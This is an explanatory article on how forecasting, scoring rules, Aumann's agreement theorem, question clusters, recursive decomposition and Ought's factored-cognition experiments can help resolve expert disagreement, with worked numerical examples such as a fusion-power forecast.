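# Debate and recursive question decomposition as methods for resolving expert disagreement

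## What it means to resolve an expert disagreement

Debate and recursive question decomposition are procedures for answering questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether two countries will go to war or when a new technology will arrive. Decomposition splits a question into sub-questions and combines their answers to answer the original. It is recursive when people also split the sub-questions, until they can answer each piece directly. *Inside a Superforecaster’s Toolbox*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes decomposition as the first step superforecasters take. Superforecasters are the people who did best in past forecasting tournaments.

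In an adjudicated debate, two sides argue for opposing answers and a third party decides. This is meant to let a judge who could not work out the answer alone tell which expert has the better case. Aggregation combines several people's forecasts into one by a fixed rule, such as an average, so nobody has to persuade anyone else.

Whether any of this works depends on what one counts as success, and on why the experts disagree to begin with.

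### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast states the probability that a precisely defined event will happen. In *This is how to settle public debates*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complains of pundits who say that unemployment "will remain high for years", a claim too vague for any later figure to disprove. A forecast that can be scored is "There is a 30% chance that the official unemployment rate drops below 5% by the end of next year".

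The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives 80% to an event that happens and 70% to one that does not. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.7, their squares are 0.04 and 0.49, and her score is 0.265. Ben gave the same two events 40% and 20%, so his squares are 0.36 and 0.04 and his score is 0.20. Ben's score is better, although he thought the first event unlikely. Someone who says 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is slightly better than Ana's score on these two.

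Analysts also minimize their expected Brier penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes 95% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², which is 0.0475. Rounding up to 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.05. During a seminar discussion of overconfident analysts in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 100% and turns out right becomes the person everyone goes to. The Brier score therefore encourages honesty only among analysts who care about their scores.

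Tetlock distinguishes calibration from discrimination. A calibrated forecaster's 70% events happen about 70% of the time. A discriminating one gives much higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Somebody who only ever says 60% or 40%, and gets those frequencies exactly right, has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24, which is hardly better than the shrug. The same perfect calibration at 90% and 10% gives 0.09. (Not everyone likes this way of scoring. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, calls Brier scores bad outright, then adds that they and logarithmic scores, the main alternative, seldom differ much in practice.)

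### Why experts disagree

Two experts can be forty percentage points apart for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one reason may do nothing about another.

Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example that is one of the easiest kinds of disagreement to resolve. Two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. The first should then put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second at 1/3. Once they tell each other those numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

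Experts may also weigh the same evidence differently. In November 2025, two camps that disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will change the world published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change, with two others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change. All of the essay's writers expected AI systems to match human experts on most existing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) within a few years. But Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks measure real work badly, so a superhuman score at repairing software is weak evidence that AI can replace software engineers. Kokotajlo's side accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work, but they disagree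 about its size and treat some of the same benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

Sometimes the parties are answering different questions. Tetlock's forecasters had to predict whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some people with strong views read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The investigators did find polonium. According to Tetlock, the best superforecasters had listed the ways it could have got there, of which assassination was only one, and so had given a higher probability.

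Differences of value are harder to see, because people often argue about them as if they were differences of fact. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) surveyed climate experts and educated non-experts. The experts agreed more strongly than the non-experts that disagreement in climate science concerned what policy to recommend and not the science itself. Policy recommendations depend on forecasts as well as values, so the survey does not isolate disagreement about values. For example, two economists can accept the same projection of damage in 2100 and recommend very different carbon taxes, because one gives less weight to the welfare of people not yet born. Brier scores can't settle this disagreement, because they measure only the accuracy of forecasts.

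Finally, experts may start from different general pictures of how the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity did, with slow adoption setting the pace. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which the usual obstacles no longer apply. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement with the other camp "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree, since their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. Molly describes the same problem in terms of "primitives", the basic concepts a person thinks with. One forecaster has a single concept of "institutional competence" and so finds two questions about how governments will handle two crises redundant, while a colleague without that concept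 finds both essential. This kind of disagreement overlaps with disagreement about how to weigh evidence, since a picture of how the world changes is partly a habit of giving some kinds of evidence more weight than others.

### Four things people mean by "resolved"

People call a disagreement resolved when the parties converge on one answer, when the answer becomes more accurate, when the parties identify the point where they differ, or when they can make a decision despite their difference. One of these can happen without the others.

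Experts can agree without being accurate. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) describe two people who each flip a fair coin in private and must forecast whether the two results differ. Each says 50%. Both are perfectly rational, and they agree immediately, but they learn nothing, even though together they know the answer. The same problem could arise in practice if two manufacturers each picked one of two incompatible plugs, and one analyst knew only the first choice while another knew only the second. Asked whether the products will fit together, both analysts would say 50%. They could quickly settle the question by sharing their reasons, but not by exchanging forecasts.

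Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false consensus of this kind cannot arise when the private information is independent once the outcome is known, as with two thermometers whose errors are unrelated. The risk therefore comes from facts that matter only in combination. They also describe herding, a related but more common problem in which people see only which of two products others chose, and the group ends up with the worse product even though its members together knew enough to pick the better one. Simple deference can also reduce accuracy. Suppose one expert says 90%, a colleague says 30%, and the first adopts the colleague's forecast. If the event happens, the pair's average Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.49. If both had kept their forecasts and someone had averaged them, the resulting 60% would have scored 0.16, improving accuracy without the experts converging.

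Opponents who work together tend to locate their difference without converging. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree on what to test or ask, with no judge to decide between them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had been through one, which asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the joint studies had shown when the colleague's intuition holds and when their own does, so both gained knowledge without having to give up a theory. The pattern is starker in disagreements about threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they began. Opponents on AI risk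 also barely moved in the experiment behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, though they could summarise each other's arguments well.

The two AI camps show how people can agree on what to do while they still disagree about what will happen. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They differ wildly about the long run, but they could jointly recommend that AI developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors examine the systems, that whistleblowers get stronger protection, and that nobody give current AI autonomous control of critical systems. This agreement may be all a legislator needs to decide whether to require audits, but it is of little use to an investor who wants to know what the world will look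 like in 2040.

### Aumann's theorem, and why experts escape it

A famous result by Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. He proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person would hold before receiving any particular evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen entirely different evidence and don't reveal it to each other.

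The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge, meaning that both people can rule out everything outside it, both know that they can, and so on. If Ana's probability for the event is common knowledge, she would give the same number in every situation in that set, so that number must be the event's probability given the whole set. The same is true of Ben's. Because Ana and Ben share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so their numbers must be equal.

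Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still rationally disagree. Aumann constructs a case with four equally likely states in which one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and both know this, but neither has reason to revise because the second cannot be sure that the first knows the 1/3. They can close the gap by repeatedly announcing their estimates and revising them. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005, in a result that *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) restates, that the number of messages needed grows at most in proportion to 1/(ε²δ), where ε is the gap the two will tolerate and δ is the chance of still being further apart than that. For a gap of 0.1 and a chance of 10%, the bound is 1,000 times some constant, however much evidence each side holds.

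Real experts meet almost none of the conditions of Aumann's theorem, and the common prior is the most doubtful. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he did not think this conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of systematic bias in handling information. That suspicion violates another assumption, that each person updates correctly and trusts the other to do so.

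The assumption that opinions are common knowledge fails too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes how hard it can be for a group to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge, and it is hard to expect honesty from people with a public position to defend. In a talk on Edge, Tetlock says the first big problem with high-stakes policy debates is that accuracy is not the participants' main motive. The theorem also assumes calculations that may be too hard for anyone to do, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* looks for versions that a limited reasoner could carry out.

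Aumann concluded that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the difference lies in "innate" priors, and this still seems right. When two experts have talked for weeks and remain far apart, missing information is no longer the most likely explanation. They need to find out what else divides them, and their two probabilities don't contain enough detail to show it.

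### From one large dispute to many small questions

A bet can produce a winner without resolving the disagreement behind it. In early 2014 the economist Tyler Cowen bet his colleague Bryan Caplan that American unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. Within two years it was 4.9%. Cowen conceded the bet, but he pointed out that the share of the population in work had hardly changed and said that he felt like the winner. The biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a similar bet to the economist Julian Simon on the price of five metals between 1980 and 1990, and dismissed the loss. Tetlock, who tells both stories, thinks Ehrlich had a point, since he might well have won with a different starting year.

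*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the general problem: policy debates rest on clashing predictions, which in turn rest on elaborate theories that a failed prediction rarely shakes. One number is too small a test for a theory of population and resources, but the theory itself is too vague to score. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and he proposes question clusters to deal with it. A cluster is a set of small questions, each of which will have a definite answer by a definite date and bears a little on the large question. For "Will China become more aggressive?" he suggests asking about, among other things, clashes with Japan around the contested islands of the East China Sea, fishing rights in the South China Sea, sales of drones, and defence spending.

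Many weak questions can together provide strong evidence. Suppose that each question has a 60% chance of a "yes" if China is turning aggressive and a 30% chance if it isn't, and that an observer starts out 50% confident that it is. A single "yes" doubles the odds and raises the observer's confidence to 67%, which leaves plenty of room to explain the answer away. Five "yes" answers out of five multiply the odds by 32, for a probability of 97%. Three "yes" and two "no" give about 72%. Tetlock welcomes such split results because they suggest that the truth lies somewhere between the camps.

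The calculation assumes that the answers are independent of one another, given China's intentions. If a single quarrel with Japan produces three of the five incidents, the true shift is much smaller. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Tetlock's seminar, objected that each event might have its own local cause, in which case together they might not indicate an aggressive China. Tetlock granted that nothing follows with certainty but held that the cluster still favors that conclusion. It will do so only if the small questions are the right ones. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes the same point about forecasting catastrophes, where short-run questions help only if the events they ask about are precursors of the disaster.

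This is why Tetlock wants the opponents to write the questions. Each camp would propose ten or twenty questions on which it expects to do better, and would say beforehand how much a bad result would change its view. A camp wins outright if it forecasts better on both its own questions and its opponents'. Tetlock admits that a famous pundit has little to gain, because fans already expect a victory and the best plausible result is to break even. Simon and Ehrlich discussed a second bet on a large basket of measures but never made it, partly because they could not stand each other. For such cases, Tetlock suggests a neutral arbiter, perhaps a think tank.

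## Splitting a question into nested sub-questions

Tetlock's question clusters don't specify how to combine the small answers into a large one. Decomposition usually combines them with an arithmetical rule, and the right rule depends on how the sub-questions relate.

### Ways of splitting

Multiplicative decomposition is for events that need several things to go right. The blogger niplav (2024) gives the example of whether someone's wife will bring bread home from the bakery today. She has to remember (75%), the car has to work (99%), the bakery has to be open (70%), and it must still have bread (90%). The product is 47%. Every number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, so 90% is the chance that there is bread left given that she remembered, the car worked and the bakery was open. In symbols, if X happens if and only if Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ all happen, then

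P(X) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ | Y₁) × P(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂).

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula is the chain rule of probability. It is easy to forget the "only if". If she could also walk to the bakery, she doesn't need the car, and the product is too low. (Some critics think such chains come out too low as a rule, a complaint known as the multiple-stage fallacy.)

Additive decomposition is for events that can happen in different ways. Suppose there is a 12% chance that a private plant will be the first fusion plant to supply a grid by 2040, and an 8% chance that a public plant will be. The chance that any fusion plant will supply a grid by then is 20%. The probabilities can be added only because the two outcomes are mutually exclusive. Adding the chance that any private plant will supply a grid to the chance that any public plant will would double-count futures in which both do. Asking about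 the first plant prevents this, although a joint venture still has to be classed as either private or public.

Shared errors distort a product more than a sum. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Adding two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a sum that is only 20% too high.

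A forecaster can also combine both rules by considering what happens if a related event does or doesn't occur. Suppose the related event has a 30% chance, and the main event has a 30% chance if the related event occurs and a 6% chance if it doesn't. The forecast for the main event is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 13%. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an imaginary expert also moves from 10% to 13% this way, after thinking harder about a single related event.

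A Fermi estimate applies the same idea to quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong ask how many copies a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell in a year. Most people would say they have no idea, but they know enough to reject both 100 million and 1,000. They could do better by guessing that 1% of America's roughly 130 million households keep an exotic animal and that 2% of those would subscribe, which gives 26,000 subscribers. Both guesses are easier to argue about than a guess at the total.

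In the loosest form of decomposition, the sub-answers inform somebody's final judgment instead of feeding into a formula. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, uses this form and describes it in *Issue Decomposition* (2022). Analysts start from a broad strategic issue and list its drivers, the things that directly influence it. They split large drivers into sub-drivers, and for each they pick signals, which are specific events or measurements that forecasters can put a number on. In Tetlock's question about China, for example, territorial disputes would be a driver, the quarrel over the East China Sea islands a sub-driver, and a clash with Japan by a given date a signal. Once the forecasts are in, subject experts help to work out how they interact and to combine them in a report, a dashboard or an index, a step the Initiative calls recomposition. Because this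 step depends on the experts' judgment, two experts could draw different conclusions from the same forecasts.

The company Cultivate Labs developed the method from techniques that American intelligence analysts use, and the Initiative presents it as a combination of forecasting and scenario planning. A scenario describes one way the future might go. Planners pick a few uncertainties, imagine some combinations of outcomes, and prepare for each. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties allow 1,024 combinations, so planners must leave out nearly all of them, and a vivid scenario may be very unlikely. A multiplicative or additive decomposition, by contrast, has to cover every way the event could happen.

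A list of considerations differs from a set of nested sub-questions because it doesn't show how much each item should count or whether two items are really the same point. For fusion, a fair list might be that magnets have improved, investors are interested, and big projects run late. Someone could accept all of it and still estimate either 5% or 39%.

### The recursive procedure

According to niplav, a forecaster working alone on any question can estimate the answer directly, split the question multiplicatively, or split it additively. Each part then becomes a new question with the same three choices.

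Two people who disagree can save themselves most of this work, because they only need to go down the branch where they differ. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, describes such a procedure for two disputants and an observer called Judy who wants to know the truth. With some bookkeeping added for probabilities, it goes like this:

1. Each disputant writes down a probability for the main question.
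2. They agree on a split, and on what each sub-question means.
3. Each answers all the sub-questions alone and combines the answers. If the result doesn't match the probability from step 1, they have to decide which of the two they believe.
4. They find the sub-question that accounts for most of the gap and talk about it, sharing their evidence and any quick arguments.
5. If they still disagree, that sub-question becomes the main question and they return to step 2.
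6. They stop when no sub-question divides them much, or when the one that does is simple enough for Judy to assess directly.
7. They put the answer back into the tree and recompute everything above it.

Judy gives the disputants something definite to disagree about, since each is in effect predicting what she will eventually believe. Christiano accepts that the procedure can therefore at best draw out what follows from her beliefs and standards of evidence. The answer may be bad if those beliefs or standards are bad.

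### An example: fusion power by 2040

Suppose Ana and Ben are experts on fusion, and that someone asks them whether a fusion plant will supply electricity to a grid by 2040. Ana says 39% and Ben says 5%. They agree that three things have to happen. Someone must demonstrate a working reactor, someone must then finance a plant, and the builders must then deliver it by 2040. These are their (made-up) numbers:

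| Sub-question | Ana | Ben | Ana ÷ Ben | Natural log of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Financing, given demonstration | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| Delivery, given both | 0.70 | 0.12 | 5.83 | 1.76 | 86.0% |
| Whole question | 0.39 | 0.05 | 7.78 | 2.05 | 100% |

Ana's answer is 7.78 times Ben's. Because the probabilities multiply, the ratios between their probabilities on the three sub-questions also multiply to 7.78. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each sub-question can be assigned a percentage of the gap. About 86% of the disagreement is about delivery, and 6.5% is about plasma physics.

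So they split delivery into licensing, construction in time, and reliable operation. Ana gives 0.9 × 0.87 × 0.9, which is 0.70, and Ben gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75, which is 0.12. By the same arithmetic, construction time accounts for 83% of the delivery gap and about 71% of the whole disagreement. If Ana adopted Ben's figure for construction and changed nothing else, her overall estimate would drop from 39% to 9%, and if Ben adopted hers, his would rise from 5% to 22%.

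Ana and Ben disagree mostly about how long it takes to build the first plant of a new kind. They can use records of planned and actual completion dates for other first-of-a-kind power stations to inform their answers. They may still disagree about which stations count as similar, but that is a much narrower disagreement than their original one. If both of them settle on 50% for this sub-question after seeing the records, Ana's overall estimate becomes 23% and Ben's becomes 13%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 1.8 because of small differences in their answers to the other sub-questions.

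The shares need careful interpretation because logarithms exaggerate differences between small probabilities. If Ben had given delivery a probability of 6% instead of 12%, the logarithmic gap would have grown by a third, but his final answer would have fallen only from 5% to 2.5%, a difference that might not matter to an investor.

### How argument and intuition build on each other

Ana's 0.87 for construction was an intuition, and so were most of the other numbers. Christiano defends checking one intuition by replacing it with six more, using the example of an economist who wants to know how a steel tariff affects employment. She starts by building simple textbook models and calculating the answer. After enough of these, she can guess the result without the calculation. She can then ask a harder question, such as which complications would overturn the simple model, and use her fast guesses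 to check each complication (for example, friction in the labour market). After enough of those arguments, she can guess which assumptions matter and move on to still harder questions.

On this account, an intuition is a fast approximation of a long argument, and each round of arguments trains better intuitions for the next. The economist learns only what was already implicit in the textbook assumptions, so she would do better to train on data from real tariffs where they exist. Christiano argues for the method because the relevant data often don't exist. For example, nobody can yet check their intuitions about what the world will be like in twenty years.

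He also thinks people misdescribe what they gain from an argument. They notice that it changed their answer to one question, but if it surprised them, they should also adjust the intuition that misled them, and this will change their answers to many other questions. He thinks "99% of the important stuff" is in this broader adjustment. So if the records lower Ana's construction figure from 0.87 to 0.5, she should also reconsider her 80% for demonstration, which the same optimism about engineers' schedules may have raised.

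Christiano admits he has little empirical evidence that this works, and says testing it would be a massive scientific project. The account is plausible for mathematics, where practice visibly improves intuition and a proof can correct it. It is more doubtful for questions about the distant future, where a group could train its intuitions on its own arguments for years and become practiced at reasoning wrongly.

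### Factored cognition

Unlike Ana and Ben, workers in factored cognition don't know what their sub-questions are for. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, defines the method as breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand out tasks to 100 copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can call on 100 more, the resulting tree of workers has over 10,000 people and provides about 2,500 hours of labour, though nobody in it has thought for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which questions such a tree could answer, partly because it hoped to train AI systems on records of people's small reasoning steps.

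The isolation would be useful in a dispute between experts, because a worker who estimates construction times without knowing about Ana and Ben can't tilt the answer to help either of them. But it also prevents anyone from building up the intuitions that Christiano's economist relies on. Ought's example of a question that one person can't answer in 15 minutes comes from an unfamiliar branch of physics, and it's not obvious how 10,000 people with 15 minutes each would learn the subject between them.

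Ought's first experiments with people were rather rough, and the results were discouraging. From September to November 2018, volunteers solved programming puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes and then passing their notes and code to a stranger. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the longest chain, of 41 players, a bug in a single line of code was never fixed because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes needing all ten minutes to read what others had tried, and making the most progress when the notes contained a task that needed no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

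This result doesn't show that people are unable to factor problems, because the relay didn't require anyone to split anything. Ought (2018) also notes that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even without the handovers. In a separate series of seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people used a web application called Mosaic to split questions into trees. Most were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time.

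In 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces, reasoning that checking is often easier, as with a Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a music review said but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. Ought said that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. One tree grew to 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months the top-level question still had no answer.

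The next experiment was the most informative, and it used much smaller trees. Ought (2020) had its staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. For each claim, they built a small argument from supporting claims and quotations, and a second person added quotations that undermined it. Participants then judged single steps without seeing the others. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

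There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-layer arguments, the method passed 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting everything would have given 51%, but Ought chose the settings behind the 69% result after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. The results also don't show that two layers worked better than one, which would have to be true for recursion to help.

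The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The supporting claims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic take on history, not its politics. Judges missed this gap, which is hard to notice for a worker who sees only one piece of the argument. The person writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, and no quotation showed the gap. True claims also failed when a reviewer praised a film through the tone of a whole paragraph, because no short quotation conveyed the praise.

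### Where the method struggles

Sub-questions that depend on each other are a problem even for Ana and Ben. They asked about construction "given financing", but didn't say when the financing arrives. Perhaps Ben thinks it is equally likely to come early or late, and gives the builders a 35% chance of finishing by 2040 if it comes early and 5% if it comes late. His 20% would then be the average. Ana may agree with him about how long construction takes but expect it to start earlier. In that case they disagree about the start date, which neither of them wrote down, and the records of old power stations won't settle it. They can fix this by asking whether construction will finish within eight years of financing, and making the start date a separate sub-question. In factored cognition, someone would have to realise that the date matters and give it to the worker along with the question.

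When sub-questions depend on one another, experts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which any factor can influence several others, each with its own conditional probabilities. niplav thinks recursive decomposition resembles a Bayesian network but handles conditional probabilities less well. However, a network requires the experts to estimate many more numbers.

Experts may also reject each other's breakdown, as with Molly's two forecasters, who break down the competence of governments differently. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which reports joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, recommends that each expert forecast on the other's tree as well as their own, rather than imposing one tree on both. Perhaps Ben dislikes Ana's chain because he thinks everything depends on whether solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper. He gives that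 an 80% chance, and puts the chance of a fusion plant at 2% if they do and 17% if they don't, which again comes to 5%. Ana accepts his 80% but fills in 15% and 40%, and gets 20%. She got 39% on her own tree, so at least one of her answers is wrong, and she can see this without accepting anything Ben believes about fusion. She may have forgotten about competition when she estimated the financing.

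Sometimes a disagreement is spread across many sub-questions. If Ana's numbers were 1.5 times Ben's on each of five sub-questions, her answer would be 7.6 times his, almost the same gap as before, but no single sub-question would be worth arguing over. Christiano expects this in complicated disputes, where he thinks the number of sub-questions that divide two people can be astronomically large. He suggests running the procedure many times and letting each person slowly absorb the other's intuitions, which might take as long as it took to form them. If the two never converge, Judy can average their views or give more weight to whoever has been right more often. He also concedes that the procedure can't help someone who thinks the other side is reporting its evidence selectively, in which case Judy just has to decide whom to believe.

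Finally, the parts can be harder to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year. The correct answer was 2,800. Direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and estimates built from sub-questions by a factor of about 47. Each part was as uncertain as the total, and the errors in the parts weren't independent, so multiplying the parts increased the error. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are relatively easier, and their errors aren't all in the same direction. People are bad at judging the last condition because they'd need to know their own biases.

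This gives Ana and Ben another reason to stop splitting the question. If they divide construction time into magnet supply, welder training and weather, they will soon be guessing about things neither of them knows, and differences between those guesses do little to explain why they disagreed about fusion.

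## Whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate

It isn't obvious that splitting a question helps a forecaster working alone get a better answer. Ana and Ben split theirs for a different purpose, to find out where they differed.

### The argument for splitting

The argument has three premises. The first is that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Few people could say how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, but most have some idea how many Americans smoked and how many cigarettes a smoker smoked per day. The second is that errors in the parts partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. The third is that combining the parts adds no new error, since a calculator does it. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) made roughly this argument in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, and added that people who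 split a problem consider more factors.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people's direct guesses at a quantity are typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the quantity is the product of four parts, each of which they typically get wrong by a factor of 2. If the four errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of 4. If all four errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. Decomposition is therefore more accurate than a direct guess only in the first case.

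If each of n parts has a typical error of s on a logarithmic scale, the product's typical error is s√n when the errors are independent and sn when they are fully shared. Both are larger than s, so the product is typically less accurate than its parts, and cancellation only slows the growth of the error. If people got each of four parts wrong by a factor of a little over 3, even independent errors would typically leave the product wrong by a factor of 10, which is no better than guessing. In a sum, independent errors do shrink as a percentage of the total. Four equal parts that are each typically off by 20% in unrelated directions give a total that is typically off by 10%.

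The third premise holds only if the formula is right. By definition, the number of cigarettes smoked equals the number of smokers times the average number each one smokes, but a fusion plant might not need exactly the three steps Ana and Ben agreed on.

### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested the argument on 151 students at the Wharton School. They gave about half of each class a question such as the one about tobacco, and gave the other half a list of sub-questions whose answers the researchers then combined. They scored each answer by how many times too large or too small it was. In 13 comparisons across five questions and three groups of students, the combined answers were significantly more accurate in nine and slightly less accurate in only one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20%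 of the combined answers.

The gains were largest where people knew least. Splitting hardly helped with the number of families in the country, which students could already guess to within about 40%. It helped most with a radio contest in which Philadelphia schools sent in 66.5 million handwritten postcards. In one group the typical error on that question fell from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is a big improvement and still a useless estimate. (The published paper misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong later noted that other papers had repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.)

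Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the splits for the students, and picked parts that people had fairly good information about. A forecaster with a new question has to make their own split. In a small side test, 11 students who made their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who received ready-made ones, although the difference wasn't significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only with large, unfamiliar numbers, and tested this with 280 people and ten questions. The table gives the typical factor by which people's estimates were wrong.

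| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct guess | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 3.5 million square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
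| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest | 4.2 billion bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. The gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance, as could the losses for presidents, bank failures and *TV Guide*. But the pattern fits what MacGregor and Armstrong expected, and they concluded that decomposition had a more limited value than researchers had thought.

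People also estimated how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, and 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33%, and 9% were. So the split answers were no more likely to be nearly right. Splitting seems to prevent wild guesses, which matters a great deal if people would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 93.

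Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a middle estimate of each quantity and a range almost certain to contain the true value. Splitting a quantity into parts had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or on how well the ranges matched the true values, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. But direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates built from parts tended to be too high.

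The results are better for regular series of data, such as monthly sales. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, had people forecast such series with a graphical program. They drew the trend, which the program removed from the chart, and then did the same with the seasonal pattern. Finally, they judged what was left, and the program recombined the parts. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people working without help, and also more accurate than a standard statistical method, exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data. The program contributed to this result by letting people look at each pattern separately.

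Reviewers have read this literature very differently. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) counted 21 comparisons and calculated an average error reduction of 35% from the 13 that reported a size. They said they could find no study in which following any of their guidelines, including the one on decomposition, had harmed accuracy. This is odd, because Armstrong had co-written the paper behind the table above. Perhaps they thought the guideline didn't apply to the small numbers. Many of their comparisons involve statistical models, such as forecasts of air travel built up from 179 separate airports, and provide little evidence about human judgment. In one that does involve judgment, a 2004 study, seven teams of experts forecast how long projects would take, and their errors were 49% smaller when they estimated the pieces and added them up.

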